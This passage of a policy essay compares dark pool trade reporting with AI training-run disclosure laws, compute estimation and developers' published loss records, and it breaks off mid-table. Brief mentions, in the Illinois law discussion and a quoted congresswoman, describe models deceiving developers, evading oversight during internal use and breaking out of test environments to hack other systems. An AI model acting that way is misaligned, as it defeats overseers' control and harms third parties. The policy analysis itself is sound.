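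Accurate reports can mislead too. Pipeline announced that its pool had traded a record 26,639,000 shares on March 21, 2006, and said that traders were finding "natural liquidity", meaning genuine investors on the other side. The SEC found that trading between customers had fallen from the day before. Pipeline's affiliate accounted for the whole increase in volume. The trades were real, so accurate reports of them would not have contradicted the announcement. Weekly totals naming the pool, which FINRA began publishing eight years later, would have made the claim look better supported.

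The affiliate's method also increased the volume on the tape. If it bought 40,000 shares on an exchange and sold them to the fund in the pool, the tape would show 80,000 shares traded. A direct match between the fund and the original seller would have added only 40,000. Both reports would be accurate, and an automatic check for duplicates would not flag them.

### Britain's undercounted trades

The United Kingdom has had a larger counting problem. British firms report off-exchange trades, but the country has no live tape combining share trades from every venue. Rules that took effect in 2018 allowed private companies to run one, but none applied. Many people have therefore judged the market by the London Stock Exchange's central order book, which leaves out trades in dark pools, with dealers and on other venues. Some companies have cited London's apparently thin trading as a reason to list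 in the United States.

*FCA Wants to Prove London's Markets Are More Liquid Than Many Think* (Kirui, 2026) cites an estimate by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, that the total value of trading from January to September 2025 was roughly four times the order-book figure. MoneyAM quotes the FCA as saying that the total "appears to be around four times as large". Both accounts also mention 270 million transactions, but that is the number of trades on the order book. The multiple refers to the value of trades, so it doesn't mean that there were more than a billion of them.

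*London Dark Trading Volumes Dwarf Official Figures, FCA Finds* (Holloway, 2026) reports that dark trading may be worth up to three times what exchange data suggests. This could fit a market where total trading is worth four times the trading on the order book, because trading away from the order book would then be worth three times as much as trading on it. But some of that trading happens on other public venues and so isn't dark, and Holloway's figure could instead compare dark trading with an earlier estimate of dark trading.

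The FCA made a more cautious claim when it began publishing its own daily figures in July 2026. Its *Policy Statement for the framework for a UK equity consolidated tape* (2026) describes them as "a more comprehensive estimate of daily liquidity than certain existing data sources". The figures appear the day after trading and give the number of transactions, the number of shares traded and the total value for each listed share. The FCA's *Market activity reporter for shares* explains that they cover trades on UK venues and off-exchange trades reported in the UK. They therefore leave out any trades that firms failed to report.

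Adding all reported transactions together can produce a total that is too high for some purposes. For example, when an investor hands over shares as security for a loan, the transfer doesn't show what anyone would pay for them. The FCA (2026) publishes both a "total" and an "adjusted" figure for each share. UK rules already exclude from public reports some off-exchange transactions that don't help set prices. The FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposes to also exclude equivalent transactions that firms report through trading venues.

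The order book leaves out some of the trading in London, but the full total may overstate how easily an investor could find someone to trade with. The FCA will stop publishing its daily estimate once a live tape starts, which it expects in 2027 or early 2028.

### How the cases came to light

If the public tape were good at exposing misconduct, it should have played some part in the six dark pool cases.

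| Operator | How the conduct came to light | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 2011 | The SEC did not explain this in its order | $1 million, plus $100,000 from each of two executives |
| Liquidnet, 2014 | SEC examiners noticed possible problems with access to data | $2 million |
| UBS, 2015 | SEC examiners questioned the order type | $14.5 million |
| ITG, 2015 | An executive confessed inside the firm; the SEC did not explain in its order how it found out | $20.3 million |
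| Barclays, 2016 | New York's attorney general sued the bank | $70 million, half of it to New York |
| Credit Suisse, 2016 | An SEC examination led to the investigation | $84.3 million, including $30 million to New York |

SEC examiners played a part in three of the cases. The SEC didn't credit the tape with exposing any of them, although gaps in the Pipeline and ITG accounts make it impossible to rule out a tip from someone who had noticed odd trading. The tape was poorly suited to that anyway, since it omits names and most of the leaks involved orders that had not yet traded.

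UBS's violations were probably the easiest to catch on the tape, because a trade at $50.002 would have appeared at that price. However, the SEC bans orders priced in fractions of a cent but not trades at those prices. A trade may legally occur at $50.015, halfway between $50.01 and $50.02, and a dealer may give a customer a slightly better price than the public one. Trades from the illegal orders would have been mixed in with many legal ones. The pool's user manual would have been a much better clue, since it used $50.002 as an example of how the order type worked, but UBS had told the SEC in its confidential filing that the pool had no manual.

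These cases also cannot show how common such leaks were. The SEC chose which pools to examine, so the pools without settlements may have been honest or may have escaped attention. Six settlements among the roughly 29 pools active in 2009 therefore don't imply a misconduct rate of one in five.

Two of the fined firms later settled new charges. The SEC says ITG paid another $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the antifraud laws and the dark pool rules. FX News Group's *Liquidnet to pay $5M civil penalty to resolve SEC charges* reports that Liquidnet paid another $5 million in a case that again included a failure to protect customers' trading information. Bill Singer, who publishes BrokeAndBroker, dismissed the 2016 settlements as "check-book regulatory diplomacy" that deterred nobody. Two repeat cases are too few to prove him right, and firms that the fines deterred would not appear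 in the enforcement record.

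## What AI laws require and what developers publish about training runs

SEC examiners could investigate dark pools because each pool had to file a description of its operations and keep records of its orders. A government that wants to investigate a training run may not know the run exists. The United States briefly required developers to report their largest runs, and the European Union now requires a similar notice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require a report when a developer releases a model. Members of Congress have also proposed three bills.

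In the table, "large" developers under the three state laws are those with revenue of more than $500 million a year.

| Rule | Who files | Trigger and deadline | Contents | What the public sees | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | Companies training or planning a model above 10^26 FLOP | Planned or current training; continuing reports | Training activities, security, safety tests | Nothing | Everything |
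| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Passing the threshold, or knowing that the model will; two weeks | Evidence about the threshold | A list of models | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Release of a model; safety incidents within 15 days | Uses and restrictions; risk summaries from large developers | Release reports, safety frameworks, a yearly anonymized incident report | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
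| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Release; incidents within 72 hours | As in California, plus who owns each large developer | Release reports, safety frameworks | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Release; incidents within 72 hours; yearly audit of large developers | As in New York, plus audit findings | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | As in California |
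| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Release; incidents; yearly audit of large developers | Capabilities, uses, restrictions, risk assessments | Release reports, redacted audit reports, a registry of developers | As in California |

### Reports before and during training

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. Any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planned to, had to describe its training activities and how it protected them. It also had to report who held the trained model's parameters and how the model performed in safety tests.

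Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second separately had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take under 12 days at that speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of it. A government with both kinds of report could have compared a developer's account of a run with the machines available to do it.

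In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would include training runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. Under the executive order, the government would have learned of runs in advance, much like seeing the pension fund's order before the trade, and the public would have learned nothing. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the state laws use the same threshold as the revoked order.

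The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computation well ahead, so the notice can be due before training starts. The Commission then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the provider can argue otherwise.

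The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. Another article requires officials and anyone else who applies the Act to respect confidentiality. The provider must also keep technical documents that cover the computation used and the training time. It gives these to the EU's AI Office on request but does not have to publish them.

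An entry on the list identifies the model and usually means that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can list a smaller model on other grounds. The list therefore names the model without saying how much compute it took, almost the opposite of the tape, which reports a trade's size without naming the parties. The Act sets a deadline for the notice but not for adding the model to the list.

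### Reports at release

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the act as closely following California's law, and New York has since amended it to match that law more closely. Illinois enacted its own frontier AI safety law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for separate states.

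All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. In share trading, the closest equivalent is a public filing, required of each dark pool since 2019, that describes how the pool operates. Neither document records the company's trades or training runs.

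The release report comes nearer to a record of individual models. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, lists its contents:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- its languages and types of output
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

Large developers also disclose summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The disclosures omit the training run's size, dates and hardware.

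A release report still reveals a little about the size of the training run. Only models above 10^26 FLOP need one, so a reader can infer that the model passed that level. The inference is unreliable, though, because a developer may put the same facts in a longer document that it would have published for a smaller model anyway.

The laws count computation for each model, not for each run. In Illinois, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major change. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on later stages therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would pass the threshold alone. This makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting a run. But the total excludes any failed run that never contributes to a finished model.

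Redaction is mostly up to the developer. The Illinois text lets it black out trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. The auditor sees the unredacted documents but may have to read them at the developer's office without taking notes. The state ordinarily gets a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Much of the confidential information therefore stays with the company, whereas in off-exchange trade reporting the regulator, FINRA, holds it.

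Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation in all three states and $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. Pipeline, a small dark pool, paid a $1 million penalty in 2011. For a company that spends far more than that on a single training run, the threat to its reputation probably matters more than the fine.

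The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure before setting technical standards, but it doesn't settle what developers should have to disclose. Requiring a FLOP count would be no more prescriptive than requiring a list of supported languages.

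### California's yearly incident report

Under California's law, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a public report each year, starting January 1, 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about the safety incidents it has reviewed. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The delay depends on when in the year the developer discovers the incident. If it discovers one on January 5, 2027, it has until January 20 to tell the state, and the incident might appear in a report at the start of 2028, almost a year after discovery. An incident discovered on December 1 might appear only a month after discovery. FINRA's delays run from the end of each trading week, so they vary by only a few days between trades.

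California sets no minimum number of incidents or developers for a published figure, so a total could cover only two companies, and each could subtract its own number to find the other's. The office could withhold such a figure because it must leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, but the law doesn't explain how to judge when a total is safe to publish. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Other states could easily copy how it handles small totals, whether its approach is good or bad. The Illinois text calls for a similar report by January 2029.

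The reports cover incidents, not training runs. The Illinois definition of an incident covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control, other catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a year had 50 large training runs and no such incident, the report would not mention any of the runs.

### Congress and the White House

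Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would keep a public registry of large developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill as introduced describes a registry of companies, with a separate report when a company releases a model. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on the same subjects.

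Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally on it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two more recent proposals and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. It describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent organizations.

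The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. The provision most relevant to training runs would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require a company to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is an obvious input, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each run used. The government would then hold much the same information that the 2023 order called for, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

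Hashim and colleagues mention no public record of individual training runs in their account of the three bills. The bills differ mainly in how much power they would give the government over a model, and a regulator that can block a release may see little need for a public record.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then signed an accord in September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, a year before Illinois will require audits. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027.

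The accord does not specify when the auditors must finish. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, ran the SEC when it required dark pools to publish descriptions of their operations. An external auditor could see a company's training records, but the deadlines don't require anyone to publish those records.

### One run under the current rules

Suppose a large developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells its models in Europe and operates in all three states. Training starts on March 1, 2027 and continues at a steady speed for 120 days. The developer's engineers start using the finished model in July, and the developer releases it on December 1.

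| Date | Event | Who has to hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 1 | The developer settles on the size of the run | The European Commission, within two weeks |
| March 7 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nobody new |
| April 30 | The run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nobody new |
| June 29 | Training ends | Nobody new |
| From July | Engineers use the model internally | California and Illinois, if the developer has assessed the catastrophic risks of that use |
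| December 1 | Release | Everyone |

The public gets its first American report 155 days after training ends and 275 days after it starts. The European list might name the model earlier. Outside testers might have had the model for months by then, because the Illinois definition of deployment excludes giving a model to someone mainly for research or evaluation.

If the developer decides not to release the model, the event in the last row never happens. No American law would then put the model on the public record, however large the training run was or however much the company used the model. The European position is less certain, because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market.

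Lawmakers already treat internal use as a separate danger. Under the Illinois text, large developers must plan for a model that gets around oversight while the company is using it internally. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said, according to her office, that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If a developer kept its strongest models for internal use, its release reports would cover only the weaker ones.

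The quarterly summaries of internal risk fill part of the gap. Developers send them to the state while the model is still secret, and the law requires officials to limit access to people who need the information, a requirement much like the one UBS broke in its dark pool. But a summary covers the developer's assessment of risk and doesn't have to include how or when the company trained the model.

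Only large developers have to file the summaries, and the states define "large" by revenue. A company that spent billions of dollars on training but released nothing might earn too little to have to file. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer to covering such companies. It counted a company as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. A company with no revenue would still be exempt.

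A release trigger delays disclosure until the model is released, which suits facts such as the start date and size of a run. But the delay has no maximum, and the developer alone decides when it ends.

### The nearest things to a delayed public record

None of these laws puts individual training runs on a public record after a set delay. The 2023 order covered runs, but nothing was published under it. The EU publishes a list of models, not training runs, and leaves out sizes and dates. The state release reports are public and name the developer, but they are required only if a model is released. California's yearly report is anonymous and aggregated, but it covers accidents and deceptions, not training runs.

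Another California law, AB 2013, comes closest in content. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data when they make a system available to the public. The summary must include the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range, and the dates when it first used each dataset in development. A reader could use those dates to estimate when training took place. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it covers many small models, but like the other laws, it requires disclosure only when a system is released.

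A public record of training runs would therefore be new in law, though most of its parts already exist. Regulators have collected plans in confidence, published names, accepted ranges instead of exact figures, and combined reports from several companies. They haven't yet done all of this for the same set of facts. Policy groups have proposed several ways to extend the current reports.

### What developers publish voluntarily

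The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies voluntarily disclose about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 questions, each worth one point. They asked the companies to submit reports, and seven did. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

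The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

Nine of the questions concern compute:

- the computation used in the final training run
- the computation used in total, including experiments
- how long the run took
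- the type and amount of hardware
- who provided the computing
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the company divides its computing power among its teams

Many of these answers can be used to estimate others. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or roughly 0.8 to 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour. If another developer used similar chips with similar efficiency and published only its electricity use, a rival could estimate its FLOP to within about 15%. A developer that wants to hide its compute therefore has a reason to hide its electricity use too. Carbon figures are much safer to publish. AI21 put its emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes, a range too wide to reveal anything about the size of the run.

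AI21 stopped disclosing all three figures in 2025, although its overall score rose from 25 to 66 between 2023 and 2025. Its run had been less than a hundredth of the size that triggers the American laws, so a disclosure rule would need a much lower threshold to restore such figures.

Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, to about half its earlier level. Among the six companies the index has scored every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Only nine of the index's questions cover compute, so they can't account for most of Meta's fall.

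These changes are partly a product of how the index works. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025, so a company could have lost points while disclosing the same facts. Companies that prepared their own reports also tended to score higher. AI21's direct reversals are better evidence of growing secrecy, because it withheld figures of a kind it had published the year before. The index gives a point for disclosing a figure but doesn't establish whether the figure is right.

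Five of the biggest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the AI index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. This outcome is closer to FINRA's voluntary scheme for dark pools, which attracted no brokers, than to the unravelling that economic theory predicts. The index did get some companies to publish compute figures for the first time in 2024, but this voluntary disclosure didn't last.

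### Developers' reasons for secrecy

In *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and methods, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models. It applied both reasons to the whole list, although the items are very different.

Competition and safety are both plausible reasons to keep methods secret, since a rival could copy them, and so could someone who wanted a dangerous model without safeguards. Withholding a FLOP count is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can build a model from that number alone. Disclosure could still affect safety indirectly, since news of a huge run might push competitors to hurry their own. That would justify keeping the figure secret during the run, and perhaps until release, but both the safety and competitive arguments weaken once competitors can use the finished model.

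The state laws let developers redact information for similar reasons, without requiring them to show how much harm disclosing a given fact would do. A lawsuit over AB 2013 has begun to test how far courts will accept the trade-secret argument when a company has to prove it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the required summaries would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which would amount to the state taking its property without payment, and that the law forced it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had argued in general terms, without alleging that it used unusual datasets, had notably more or less data than its competitors, or cleaned its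 data in a special way.

The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence. But it suggests that a company can't block a disclosure law just by calling a whole category of information secret. The same objection to a record of training runs would probably be weaker, at least for old runs reported in broad size bands, because a rival can copy data sources but not a size band.

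An older case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), matters more for the delay. The Supreme Court held that publishing research data a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency could be a taking that the government had to pay for if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the law had already warned that the agency might publish it. A regulator that collected compute figures under a promise of permanent secrecy might therefore have to pay to publish them years later, however stale they had become. To avoid this, it would have to announce before the first developer filed that it would publish the figures after a delay.

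## Who can learn of a training run, and whether a report can be checked

A regulator can keep only its own copy of a figure confidential. Cloud companies, electricity suppliers and former employees may each know some of the facts behind the figure, and outsiders can estimate others from public information. Regulators can use many of the same clues to check what a developer reports.

### Estimating a run from outside

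Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, estimates training compute in two main ways. One starts with the hardware and splits each chip's useful speed into its peak speed and its utilization:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but their recommendations are not the Commission's position.

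The other method starts with the model's design. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in training, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model afterward:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.

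Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more careful count, which allows for some very long training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

Suppose an outsider knew only that Meta had used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Large runs usually last two to four months, so the outsider would have to guess the run's length within that range.

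| Guess | Training time | Utilization | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days | 20% | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Middle | 90 days | 40% | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| High | 120 days | 60% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The middle guess is only about a third too high, but the highest is six times the lowest. The outsider could be fairly sure that the run had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out that it had reached the American threshold of 10^26. A wrong guess about the number format could also double or halve the estimate, because chips like the H100 work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

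The two methods agree much better when the developer has published all the inputs. For 23 models in Epoch's database, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier work found that they differed by a factor of two at most. Those models' developers disclosed the most, so estimates for secretive developers' models are probably worse.

Other public evidence mostly helps in estimating the number of chips. Satellite images can show when a data center is under construction and how much cooling equipment it has. Power permits limit how much hardware a site can run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. A site that drew 100 megawatts for 90 days would use 216 million kilowatt-hours, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the efficiency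 AI21 Labs reported in 2024. Newer chips would do more computation with the same energy.

But neither a photograph nor a permit shows whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Company announcements have the same problem. Meta announced in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on fewer than 5% of that number. Listed companies also report their spending on buildings and equipment, but usually as a total for the whole business.

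These clues are more useful in combination. If a permit limits the number of chips, photographs show when the building was ready, and the model's release sets the latest possible end date, a competitor may be able to estimate the run's actual size to within a factor of two or three. That competitor would learn little more from a public record that placed each run in a size band whose upper limit was ten times its lower limit.

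### Who sees a run from the inside

A developer training a large model has to tell other people something about it. Contracts differ, so the last column of the table below gives the usual arrangement.

| Who | What they can see | What binds them to silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Number and type of chips, network connections, hours of use | Contract, and the need to keep customers' trust |
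| Chip supplier | Size of orders, delivery dates, sometimes the site | Contract |
| Electricity supplier | Power use at the site, hour by hour | Contract and privacy rules, though permit applications are often public |
| Data vendor | The data it sold, and when | Contract |
| Evaluator | The model before release, sometimes internal research | Contract, often with a right for the developer to redact |
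| Investor | Budgets, forecasts, plans for future models | Confidentiality agreement, and securities law on trading |
| Departing employee | Anything they worked on, including methods | Confidentiality agreement and trade secret law |

The cloud company is best placed to estimate a run's size. It already collects data on its customers' workloads to bill them and monitor performance. If a customer rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them and keeps them busy for months, it is very likely training a large model. The cloud company can multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the hours they were in use to get an upper limit on the run's size, without seeing the data or the code.

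Erben and colleagues give Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of such companies, and all three also develop AI models. A developer that rents from them therefore shows a competitor the size of its project, much as customers of some dark pools showed their orders to a firm whose affiliate traded against them. A developer can avoid this by building its own data center, but then its chip and electricity suppliers learn more.

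Suppliers may also learn of a run long before it begins. Developers plan the infrastructure three to twelve months before training, settle the model's design one to three months before, and commit chips to a particular run in about the last two weeks. A chip supplier could therefore know about an order a year before training starts, though not which model it's for. An evaluator usually gets involved near the end of the run. If a public entry appeared after the run, several companies would have known some details of the run for months by then.

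Developers can also divide a run or spread it across several sites, as Kryś and colleagues report for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, so a single supplier may not see all of it.

Evaluators learn confidential information in order to publish findings. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

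METR had charted capability scores for several models with their names redacted, but a reader still guessed at what some of them were. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public models and concluded that they were versions of those models from the same pre-training run. Their scores differed from the public models' by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. dprkay also guessed the family of another unnamed model from its timing and high score. These guesses may be wrong, but dprkay made them from dates and scores alone. An anonymous register with exact dates would invite the same kind of matching.

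Departing employees are probably the greatest threat to the secrecy of a developer's methods. They can legally take their general skills to a competitor, and it is hard to prove where general skill ends and a trade secret begins. California, where many of the largest developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Publishing a training run's date and rough size on a register would add little to what a rival could learn by hiring a few well-placed employees.

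Employees are also among the few people who would know that a report was false. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, so a confidentiality agreement shouldn't stop an employee from telling the regulator that a compute figure is false.

### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a series of measurements of its models going back to GPT-3.5, from 2022. Developers seldom release such a series. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He published it anyway because he wanted developers to share safety measures and thought that was more urgent.

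The measurement is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in the test, so a lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

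OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

METR's staff then fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

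OpenAI released scores for 13 models without FLOP totals, chip counts or a description of its methods, but outsiders still learned a good deal about the company's recent history. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

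Some readers tried to work out when the runs had happened. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) used the labels on OpenAI's chart to estimate that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so another could have fit in between.

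gw's explanation for the faster improvement is that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary research and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. AI that speeds up AI research could also have contributed. The loss record doesn't settle the question, so a rival could see when OpenAI's pretraining improved without learning how to achieve the same thing.

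The information about 2023 to 2025 was old by the time it came out. In 2024, proof that pretraining had stalled might have worried OpenAI's investors and encouraged its competitors, but by November 2026 OpenAI had better models to point to. The scores from 2026 were much more recent. Publishing every score a year late would have protected OpenAI's most sensitive figures, but readers that November would have seen only the slow decline, and METR couldn't have found the break, which was the finding of greatest public interest.

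METR also needed to know that all the scores came from one company. In an anonymous list of runs by five developers, a sudden improvement at one of them could look like the ordinary difference between a strong developer and a weak one.

The factor of seven is uncertain because it depends on less than a year of recent data and, as OpenAI acknowledged, a small test sample. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens held 10% more text on average, a score of 0.90 per new token would equal about 0.82 per old one, and an uncorrected chart would understate the progress made before 2026. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

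Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. A rival that looked only at the loss record would have thought the two models were about equally capable.

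Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Competitors would want it even more, because knowing both the loss and the FLOP for each model would let them calculate how much improvement OpenAI got from a given amount of computation, a fair measure of how good its methods are. A FLOP figure that looks harmless in a register could therefore become more sensitive if the developer had already published the model's loss.

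Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI did, and a month after redacting much of METR's evidence. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was responding in kind. One developer's disclosure can evidently prompt another's, at least when commentators are publicly asking for it. But the companies divide text differently and train on different data, so it is safer to follow each company's trend than to compare their scores.

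### Deciding what belongs to a run

A developer that reports every number honestly still has a lot of freedom over the total. The table shows an invented project with five pieces of work, and its last column applies the rules that Erben and colleagues propose.

| Work | FLOP | Running total | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
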